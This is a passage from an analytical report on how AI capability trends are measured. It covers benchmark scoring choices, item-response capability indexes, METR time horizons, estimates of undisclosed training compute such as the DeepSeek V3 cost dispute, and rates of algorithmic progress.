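Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on chance. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting numbers, can turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks the runs fall into two groups, with and without the ability, and the share with it rises gradually as models grow. They found the same pattern with continuous loss measures.

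Suppose that the chance of a training run producing an ability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. The average success rate over many runs rises smoothly with size. But a developer that trains one model of each size has a 71% chance of seeing a single step from failure to success, and a 25% chance of seeing a smaller model succeed where a larger one fails. Developers normally train a frontier model at full scale only once, so a sudden new ability in one model may be an outlier produced partly by luck.

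*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) identifies one cause of the randomness. An attention pattern determines which earlier words a model draws on when it predicts the next one. In tasks such as copying a string or completing a pattern, the ability appeared abruptly when the model learned a relevant attention pattern, at a point in training that depended on the seed. Larger models learned these attention patterns earlier and more often. When the researchers copied the learned attention patterns into an earlier version of the same model, it gained the ability too, so it had lacked the ability because it lacked those patterns. It is less clear how much the timing varies. Barez and colleagues cite another comparison of seeds, in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training, though some runs differed substantially.

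If an internal change comes before the ability, researchers can use it as a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models, identical except for the seed, to predict when each would learn induction, or continuing a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it the first time. The formation of a component that attends to the previous token predicted the order in which the models learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and typically came 15% of the training run in advance. But in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, this sign produced false alarms in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Adding a second condition removed the false alarms.

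Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence for early warnings comes from looking back at finished models. Howe recorded each prediction before the data existed, which answers that criticism for small models and for abilities with a known precursor. Nobody has shown that the approach works for a frontier model or for an ability whose internal mechanism is unknown.

### Which score the claim concerns

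Anyone who claims that a result breaks a trend should test it on at least one smooth score and one all-or-nothing score, and should say which of the two the claim is about. An all-or-nothing score suits a developer's claim that a model can now complete a task unaided, because partial credit doesn't help someone who needs the finished work. It also suits a regulator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous procedure from start to finish. Claims that progress has sped up, or that each training operation now yields more capability, are about the underlying rate of improvement, which a smooth score on a suitable scale measures better.

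If both scores break, the choice of score is unlikely to be the cause. If only the all-or-nothing score breaks, the analyst should check whether the smooth trend already implied the jump, as it did in the invented series. If it did, the new ability may still matter a great deal to users, but it doesn't show that g has changed. The smooth score can also break alone, because all-or-nothing scores barely move at the extremes. Raising token accuracy from 40% to 58% leaves the share of fully correct 20-token answers at practically zero, so a flat all-or-nothing score at that level is not evidence against an advance. Two smooth scores can also disagree, as the two multipliers in TasteVal did.

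Outsiders often have only pass rates, because companies don't have to reveal the probabilities behind a closed model's answers. They can still build a smoother score by giving credit for completed steps, or by running each task many times and recording how often the model succeeds. More attempts also reduce the risk of a false zero. The model with a 31% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions would have a chance of about one in 100,000 if it made ten independent attempts at each. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that, with either kind of score, a claim of sudden emergence assumes that the model did not rely on memorised training data or other shortcuts.

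METR's 50% time horizon also turns pass-or-fail results into a smoother measure. If errors are independent, the longest answer that a model with per-token accuracy p gets fully right half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p) tokens. This is about 3 tokens at an accuracy of 0.80, 7 at 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so steady progress in reliability appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The formula leaves out the ability of agents to notice and correct their own mistakes on long tasks. If a new model were much better at recovering from errors, time horizons could jump even if it made mistakes as often as earlier models, and that would be a real change in what models can do.

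## Combining benchmarks into one capability scale

A benchmark separates models only while they score in the middle of its range, and Epoch AI finds that each benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years. A chart that covers more than two or three years of AI progress therefore has to combine several. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. By August 2025 GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME.

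### Item response theory

Test designers have a method for putting people and questions on the same scale, called item response theory. Its two-parameter version is

probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope a controls how sharply that chance rises with ability. If a is 1, the chance is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

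Fitting this formula requires a record of which questions each model got right. Ho and colleagues need only total scores, because they treat a whole benchmark as one question and its percentage score as a probability:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula was fitted by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, even after models with three or fewer scores were dropped.

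The predicted score depends on C and D only through their difference, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves it unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale's zero and unit by giving one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public ECI uses the same method with a different zero and unit. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Based on those two models, one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 ECI points, so the 0.39 units they expect from ten times the training compute would be about nine points.

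### How overlap fixes the scale

Suppose, for illustration, that three models have these scores on two benchmarks.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | 97% | 73% |

If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, its scores convert to capabilities of −1.0 for A, 2.0 for B and 3.5 for C. On the hard benchmark, B's score of 12% gives α(C − D) = −2.0, and C's 73% gives 1.0. B and C differ by 1.5 in capability and by 3.0 in α(C − D), so the hard benchmark must have a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 3.0. A later model that takes only the hard benchmark can now go on the same scale as A, which never took it.

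Linking the two benchmarks requires both B and C. If C had skipped the easy benchmark, the hard benchmark's slope could have any positive value. A slope of 1 would put C three units above B, and a slope of 4 would put it 0.75 units above. Ho and colleagues' fitting procedure would still return a single answer, but only because it adds a small penalty for large parameter values.

In practice, few models may have scores on both of the benchmarks being linked. In Epoch AI's data on three maths benchmarks, only five models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. They score 82% to 92% on GSM8K, near the top of its range, and 1% to 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, near the bottom. No model has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. The ECI also includes dozens of other benchmarks that help fill these gaps, but comparing a 2023 model with a 2025 model still involves several links, each with its own error.

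### What can create or hide a break

Small score differences near a benchmark's ceiling can decide whether a trend seems to break. If model C had scored 99% on the easy benchmark instead of 97%, its capability would be 4.6 instead of 3.5. Suppose the three models came out a year apart. Capability rose 3.0 units from A to B. The gain from B to C is 1.5 units if C scored 97%, which looks like a sharp slowdown, but 2.6 units if it scored 99%, which is close to the earlier rate.

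Mistakes in a benchmark lower its true ceiling, which can hide a break. Suppose 5% of the answer key is wrong, so that a perfect model scores 95%. With a slope of 1, a rise from 90% to 94% counts as 0.55 units if the analyst assumes a ceiling of 100%, and as 1.65 units with the true ceiling. The ECI adjusts each benchmark's floor and ceiling for this reason, but the adjustment depends on an accurate estimate of the error rate.

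New and very hard benchmarks cause the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks because most models score near zero on them. The first model to do well can then be rated too high, and its lead may shrink once other models have scores on the same benchmark.

A model with few scores can also stand out because of which benchmarks it was tested on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Suppose one benchmark overstates a model's capability by half a unit and the fit weights all benchmarks equally. The model's estimated capability then rises by 0.125, or about three index points, if it has scores on four benchmarks, and by about one point if it has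 scores on twelve.

Coverage can reverse the order of two versions of the same model. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI at medium reasoning and 149.6 at high, although the high setting did better on both OTIS Mock AIME (91% against 87%) and FrontierMath (27% against 25%). The reversal must come from the other benchmarks, which may not be the same for both settings.

A new version of a benchmark can change the slope of a trend as well as its level. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, and fitted a line relating the logarithms of their horizons on the two versions. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. An analyst who used version 1.0 for older models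 and 1.1 for newer ones would see growth speed up by about a fifth even if the models were improving at the same rate.

METR's long trend mixes the versions in this way because METR (2026) did not remeasure models from before 2023. It combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the points fitted a straight line slightly less well.

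Seven systems are too few to establish the size of the distortion. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275. A sample like this has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take 31 shared systems for the METR link, and 23 for a similar link between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Both figures assume the same scatter and spread of scores as in Costa's small samples. Choosing systems that cover the whole range of the old version could reduce the number needed.

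### The top of METR's range

METR's time horizon is also an item response model, but it uses human working time in place of estimated difficulty. The probability that a model completes a task is σ(α(log h − log t)), where t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon. Within one version of the task set, every model attempts the same tasks, so METR does not have to link separate tests. It does need enough tasks near each model's horizon, and these are becoming scarce for the strongest models.

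Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of these long tasks.

Within weeks a stronger model had nearly saturated the new version. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Doubling every four months would have given about 7.5 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is consistent with both that ordinary progress and a thirteenfold increase over Opus 4.5.

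METR has treated time-horizon measurements above 16 hours as unreliable since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. A break among the strongest models would fall in this range. Outsiders have little else to check it against, because METR's time horizons make up 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record.

The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when it succeeds at more tasks. Lewis describes an exercise that changes METR's data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed. Its horizon then falls by about 25%, because the extra successes make the curve steeper and it drops below 50% at a shorter task length. Nguyen and Fithian recalculated METR's horizons and found that giving every model the same slope predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a common slope, extra successes should raise a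 model's horizon.

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. In one such task, the models designed tests of AI systems for METR's staff, who found none of the tests useful.

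Longer tasks extend the range but make human completion times harder to establish. METR's method averages the times of people who succeeded, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Open-ended tasks also change what the scale measures. Analysts will need a link like Costa's before they can treat a difference between earlier and November horizons as progress.

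### Do the units have equal size?

Claims that the rate of AI progress doubled assume that a point gained late is worth as much as a point gained early. Lewis objects that AI capability has no scale with equal units, so equal steps on the ECI may not be equal gains in capability, just as the IQ step from 85 to 100 may not equal the step from 130 to 145. Benchmark scores are good evidence about which of two models is better, but the size of the gap between them comes from the logistic curve, which counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Another S-shaped curve would space the models differently.

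The formula fixes the intervals if every benchmark follows the same curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Lewis doubts that real benchmarks do. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any stretching of the scale that keeps the order fits equally well.

METR's time horizon estimates show how much the choice of scale can matter. They were 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, this increase was larger than all earlier progress combined. In doublings, it was 1.3, compared with about six from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. An exponential trend rises at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale, but in minutes its rate of increase doubles every few months.

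Lewis prefers the logarithm because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. On that view, exponential growth in time horizons reflects how human time increases with difficulty, and AI capability may be improving at a steady rate.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the later step impressed many people less. They suggest that frequent releases in between made the change less noticeable, or that the estimates for older models are based on too little data. Lewis thinks the method's assumptions produced the relative sizes of the steps.

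The same objection applies to the 2024 acceleration. Many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, which are good at those tasks. Lewis calculates that the average slope of ECI benchmarks from 2024 onwards is about 1.5 times that of earlier ones. If the index now measures more of what the newest models do best, their progress will look faster.

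METR's chart may have a similar flaw. The easiest quarter of its tasks comes mostly from a different collection than the rest, and the trend steepens at about the point where models move past those tasks. If the ECI and METR's chart are distorted in the same way, their agreement does not confirm that progress sped up. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The ECI may have handled the steeper benchmarks correctly, and older benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because recent models score near the maximum on them.

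### Testing the objection

One test is to refit the scale with a different curve. Ho and colleagues found that the logistic curve and a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted almost equally well, with R² values (the share of variation in the scores that the fit explains) of 0.8641 and 0.8683. Lewis says the data therefore can't show which curve is right, but he accepts that the broad trend would look much the same with either. Even the models' rank order alone has a correlation of about 0.97 with their ECI scores. The choice of curve mainly affects gaps between neighbouring models, so a claimed jump of three or four points needs this test more than a claim that progress has been faster for two years.

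The choice of curve matters much more when an analyst links two benchmarks. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, converting the scores in four ways.

| How the scores enter the fit | Slope of MMLU-Pro against MMLU |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.98 |
| Normal curve | 1.04 |
| Raw percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentages | 1.98 |

With either S-shaped curve, MMLU-Pro looks harder, but models appear to improve on it at the same rate. In raw percentages, they appear to improve 31% faster. Costa considers the S-shaped curves natural for scores with a floor and a ceiling, but does not think this makes either uniquely correct.

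If a capability scale agrees with one built in another way, that is some evidence that its spacing isn't arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. But the two scales would also agree if a distortion affected both in 2024.

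A stricter test would refit the index using only benchmarks older than the suspected break, whose designers could not have chosen questions to suit the new models. Lewis did not run it because so little data would remain that the test would probably miss a real change in the trend. If the break still appeared, that would count strongly against the idea that new benchmarks caused it. The older benchmarks would need to be hard enough that the new models don't score near the maximum. The analyst would also have to check that developers hadn't trained on the published questions, since that could produce a false break.

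Measuring capability per cost can avoid the objection. An analyst can choose a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's, and track how much compute or money a model needs to reach it. Stretching the capability scale does not change which models reach that level, and compute and money are measured in equal units. Lewis accepts that this gives a true scale for efficiency, though it doesn't measure how much more capable a model becomes when a developer spends the savings on a larger training run.

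The working formula has the same advantage if the analyst estimates both its rates at the same capability level. Stretching the scale at that level multiplies b (the gain from ten times the cost) and g (the yearly gain at fixed cost) by the same factor, so the yearly saving in compute stays the same. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly saving does not fully meet this condition, because they took b from Meta's LLaMA models but based g on the trend in frontier models, most of which were stronger.

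## Undisclosed training compute

Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability avoids the problem of uneven units, but it requires knowing the compute. Developers of the strongest models rarely publish it, so most compute figures for those models are outsiders' estimates. These can be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to create a false discontinuity or hide a real one of the size now in dispute.

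### How outsiders estimate it

The most direct method starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, large training runs typically reach 30–50%, because chips wait for memory and for one another. For example, OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. At 30% utilisation, the training run used about 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

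If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, an analyst can count the operations instead:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and about four work out how to adjust the parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Epoch AI prefers this method because hardware utilisation usually has to be guessed. In one of its analyses of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

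Closed developers publish none of these figures, so analysts try to infer them from price and speed. The price of a token, minus a guessed profit margin, gives the cost of producing it. From that cost and the speed and utilisation of the chips, analysts can estimate how many operations each token takes, and so how many parameters are active. Output speed also limits the number of active parameters, because the chips have to read all of them from memory for each new token.

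Vladimir Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, in backslashN's thread, shows how fragile such estimates are. Nesov first assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. Training a model with N active parameters and r tokens per parameter takes 6 × r × N² operations, which here is 3 × 10^26. After Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of its models that year took fewer than 10^26, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each, or about 7 × 10^25. The smaller size came from assuming that Anthropic's chips run at about 40% utilisation when serving users, instead of 60–70%. Because N is squared, a model 30% smaller takes about half the compute at the same r.

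Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models with known compute and uses it to estimate how much compute those scores would normally require. These estimates can't help an analyst detect a break in the trend, because an unusually efficient model would get an estimate that is too high, which would put it back on the trend. Epoch AI tells users to leave such estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks against compute.

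Epoch AI grades its estimates by the width of their 90% confidence intervals. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. Epoch's GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

### Why the gaps are not random

Most closed systems in Costa's record have no compute figure. Whether a system has one depends on its developer, its date and whether the model is open.

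Few open-weight releases fully document their training compute. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open releases against 24 disclosure criteria, and only two releases met the criterion for compute used in the final training run. Others gave chip-hours or a budget without enough detail on the method or on which stage of training the figure covered. Disclosure has also declined within some model families. DeepSeek met six criteria with its early models and three with its latest. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 met the criterion for final-run compute, but OLMo 3 did not.

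The effect of missing compute figures on a fitted line depends on why they are missing. If developers withheld figures only for their largest runs, the line would be less certain at the high-compute end but not biased, provided the trend is straight. The line would be biased if they withheld figures for models that perform unusually well for their compute, and a company with a better training method has good reason to keep those figures from competitors.

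Suppose two developers each train models with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The first developer's models score 98, 104 and 110. The second has better methods, and its models score 102, 108 and 114. A line through all six rises 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best model is 2 points above it. If the second developer does not disclose the compute of its best model, the line through the other five rises 5.1 points for each tenfold increase and predicts 110.6 at 10^26. An analyst who later learned the missing figure would find the model 3.4 points above this line.

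### Why errors in compute flatten the slope

Errors in the estimates that do exist bias the slope too. Suppose each score equals b times the logarithm of the true compute, plus a constant and some scatter. The analyst sees the logarithm of compute with a random error added. Least squares calculates the slope by dividing the covariance of compute and score by the variance of compute. The errors leave the covariance unchanged on average, because they have nothing to do with the scores, but they add to the variance:

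estimated slope = b × (variance of true log compute) / (variance of true log compute + variance of errors)

On a chart, the errors spread the points sideways but not up or down, which flattens the line through them. The table applies the formula to models whose true compute is spread evenly between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, with a true b of 6 points. The standard deviations come from Epoch AI's intervals, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale.

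| Quality of estimates | Standard deviation of error (powers of ten) | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 6.0 |
| Confident | 0.30 | 4.7 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 1.7 |

When errors in estimated compute lower the slope b in the working formula, they also raise g, the yearly gain at fixed cost, because compute has grown over time and some of the gains it produced are counted in g. If errors halve b from 6 to 3 and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 powers of ten, g comes out about 2 points a year too high. Ho and colleagues largely avoided this problem by estimating b from Meta's LLaMA models, whose compute is comparatively well documented.

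If an analyst gives each undisclosed model the average compute of similar models, the errors are unrelated to the estimates, so the slope stays correct instead of flattening, though the scatter grows. Some estimates also depend on the trends they are supposed to test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that recent compute figures may partly reflect assumptions about efficiency gains. It quotes a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8 for the yearly growth factor of training compute from 2022 to 2024.

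### How much hidden compute would explain a gap

When a model beats the trend by D points, an analyst can calculate how much extra compute would account for all of it. Each tenfold increase in compute adds b points, so D points require D/b powers of ten:

hidden compute = 10^(D/b) × the compute that the trend assumes

The seventh model in the earlier illustration was 4.2 points above its forecast. If b is 6, explaining that gap by compute alone would require 10^0.7, or about five, times the compute expected from the trend.

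| Gap above trend | b = 3 | b = 6 | b = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4.2 points | 25 times | 5.0 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 points | 464 times | 22 times | 7.7 times |

The estimate of how much compute would explain a gap is very sensitive to b, so a flattened slope matters a lot. An analyst who used the 2.8 from the "likely" row above would conclude that a gap of 4.2 points needs thirty times the trend's compute, call that impossible and report a break. Ho and colleagues' average implies a b of about nine points on the ECI, and their three LLaMA families give between about seven and eleven.

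The fivefold increase in compute is relative to the trend, which already includes compute growth over time. At 4.5-fold growth a year, a model released half a year after its predecessor should have 2.1 times the compute, so a model with five times the trend's compute would need more than ten times as much as its predecessor. A developer could still get the extra fivefold by using twice as many chips for 50% longer and raising utilisation from 30% to 50%.

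If errors are again assumed to be normal, an estimate of the new model's compute has about a 1% chance of being at least fivefold too low if it is confident, 13% if it is likely and 22% if it is speculative. An analyst can also include this error in the test itself. With a b of 6, the error in a likely estimate corresponds to about 3.6 points. Even if the rest of the trend is known as precisely as before, the excess of 4.2 points falls from 6.9 standard errors to 1.1, which is no evidence of a break. With a confident estimate, it falls to 2.2.

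### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The best-known dispute of this kind began in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3 and reported that its training had cost $5.6 million. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the billions American companies were spending and concluded that DeepSeek had broken the cost trend. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

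DeepSeek's training cost figure of about $5.6 million covered less than headlines implied. DeepSeek multiplied 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and its report said the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The billions of dollars that headlines cited for other companies included data centres, staff and failed runs.

The reported compute is easy to check because DeepSeek published V3's size and the amount of its training data. Counting operations gives 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The chip-hours imply between 3 and 5 × 10^24 at normal utilisation, based on the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Much of the training used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so an outsider who had only the chip-hours and used the 8-bit peak could have overestimated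 the compute by a factor of two.

The stronger argument for a break was based on final training runs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours for its largest Llama 3 model, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek had used for V3, and that V3 looked stronger. Meta had released its model five months earlier. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain, five months should cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.1. The remaining fivefold reduction would put V3 almost a year ahead of that trend.

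Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was on trend at best. He estimated that the cost of a given capability normally falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before V3, so a new model of equal quality should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He considered V3 weaker than Sonnet by an amount worth another factor of two, so an eightfold saving would be normal. Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and V3, at $5.6 million, would be ahead of the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million.

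Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and argued for export controls on chips in the same essay, but his figure for Sonnet has some support. Anthropic also told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26-operation model. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's note. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations.

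Karpathy's and Amodei's comparisons differ because Karpathy compared V3 with Meta's model and Amodei compared it with Anthropic's. Meta had chosen a simple design that used all the model's parameters for every token, and had made up for the inefficiency with more compute. Meta was also among the few developers to publish its compute, so V3 looked exceptional against a trend fitted to disclosed figures, which left out Anthropic's more efficient model.

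Later figures have barely changed the estimate for the final runs. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 had cost only $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, but that covers its whole computing capacity, which it can use for many models. V3 was cheap and efficient, and on the best available evidence it was close to the trend among leading closed developers.

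### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models and that many of its releases that year had used far fewer than 10^26 operations, 机器之心 reports. That count includes reinforcement learning, backslashN notes. Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to use more than 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and had expected about thirty such models by the start of 2027.

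If outsiders had overestimated every model's training compute by the same factor, correcting the error would shift the whole trend sideways without creating or removing a break. The error matters if it has changed over time. Suppose the estimates for older models were right and those for 2026 were four times too high, roughly the size of Nesov's revision. With a b of 6, the 2026 models would be about 3.6 points further above the trend in capability per operation than analysts had thought, so the estimates could have hidden a break.

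The disclosure also makes hidden compute a weaker explanation for strong results from models below the limit, though not for those from the largest models. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10^26 operations, and guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. Some models below the limit advanced the frontier, but those could be Opus models such as Opus 4.6, which set a company record in February.

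Mythos Preview's excess of 5.8 points in April therefore remains unexplained. If b, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, were nine points on Anthropic's index too, accounting for the excess would take 4.4 times the compute expected from the trend. For example, if the trend pointed to 5 × 10^25 operations, Mythos Preview would have needed 2.2 × 10^26, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

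Even an exact figure for the final run would leave out some of the compute behind a model. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and synthetic data as well as for training. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a model partly on the outputs of a larger one. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned from the base model of Mythos 5 in this way. If so, its own training compute would understate the compute that produced its abilities, and it could look like a break in the efficiency trend. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data for this reason.

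### How fast algorithms improve

Whether a result is a break in efficiency also depends on how fast efficiency normally improves. Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely.

| Source | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023 estimate cited by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.5-fold | – |
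| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, pretraining only | 3-fold | – |
| Amodei's figure in the DeepSeek dispute | 4-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |

The 2.5 is the yearly rate implied by a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years. Estimates disagree partly because they count different things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds another threefold a year for improvements after pretraining, such as better prompting and tool use, which would bring its total to ninefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that larger clusters need a lot of engineering just to keep chip utilisation constant. This work is easy to miss because, from outside, a company that succeeds at it seems to have bought more chips and made no algorithmic progress.

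Most of the range in Ho and colleagues' estimates comes from b, which measures how much scores rise with extra compute. Their three LLaMA families imply yearly gains of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold. The twentyfold figure comes from LLaMA 3.1, whose scores rose least with extra compute, so more of the industry's progress is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

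The rate may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could explain less than tenfold of the 22,000-fold gain. Innovations they found in other papers added less than another tenfold. This may be partly because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports the group's comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Using the transformer was equivalent to having about 6 times the compute in runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times in runs of 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 91 times at the scale Google used when it introduced the transformer in 2017.

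An analyst can't fully separate the effects of compute and algorithms in that case. A developer who scales up an existing method may gain more than the old b predicts, because the method works better at the new size. The hidden-compute formula would then overstate how much extra compute a gap requires.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows why narrowing these ranges matters. It simulates whether AI's contribution to its own research could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. The acceleration continued in 49% of the simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

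Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the true rate of algorithmic progress may be above the central estimates. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, of which 4.5-fold annual growth in compute would explain about 0.25. If compute per run had only doubled each year, it would explain 0.12 and leave 0.43 for algorithms. The compute needed for a given capability would then have fallen about thirteenfold a year, not sixfold. The thirteenfold figure becomes eightfold with LLaMA 2's b and nearly fiftyfold with LLaMA 3.1's.

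## Undisclosed scaffolds and inference spending

A developer can also raise a score without training a better model, by using more computation each time the model does a task. The scaffold controls how the system uses that computation, and developers often disclose neither the scaffold nor the amount of computation. Inference compute can partly replace training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance. Models trained with more compute still score higher at any given inference budget. But an outsider who sees only a strong score can't tell whether it came from more training compute or more inference compute.

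### How spending raises a score

The most direct way to spend more on inference is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. Another is to let it try a task several times. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will be right 89% of the time. That helps only if the scaffold can recognise the right answer. On a programming task, it can run tests. On a question with no such check, it might choose the most common answer, but if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote over many attempts will nearly always pick the wrong one.

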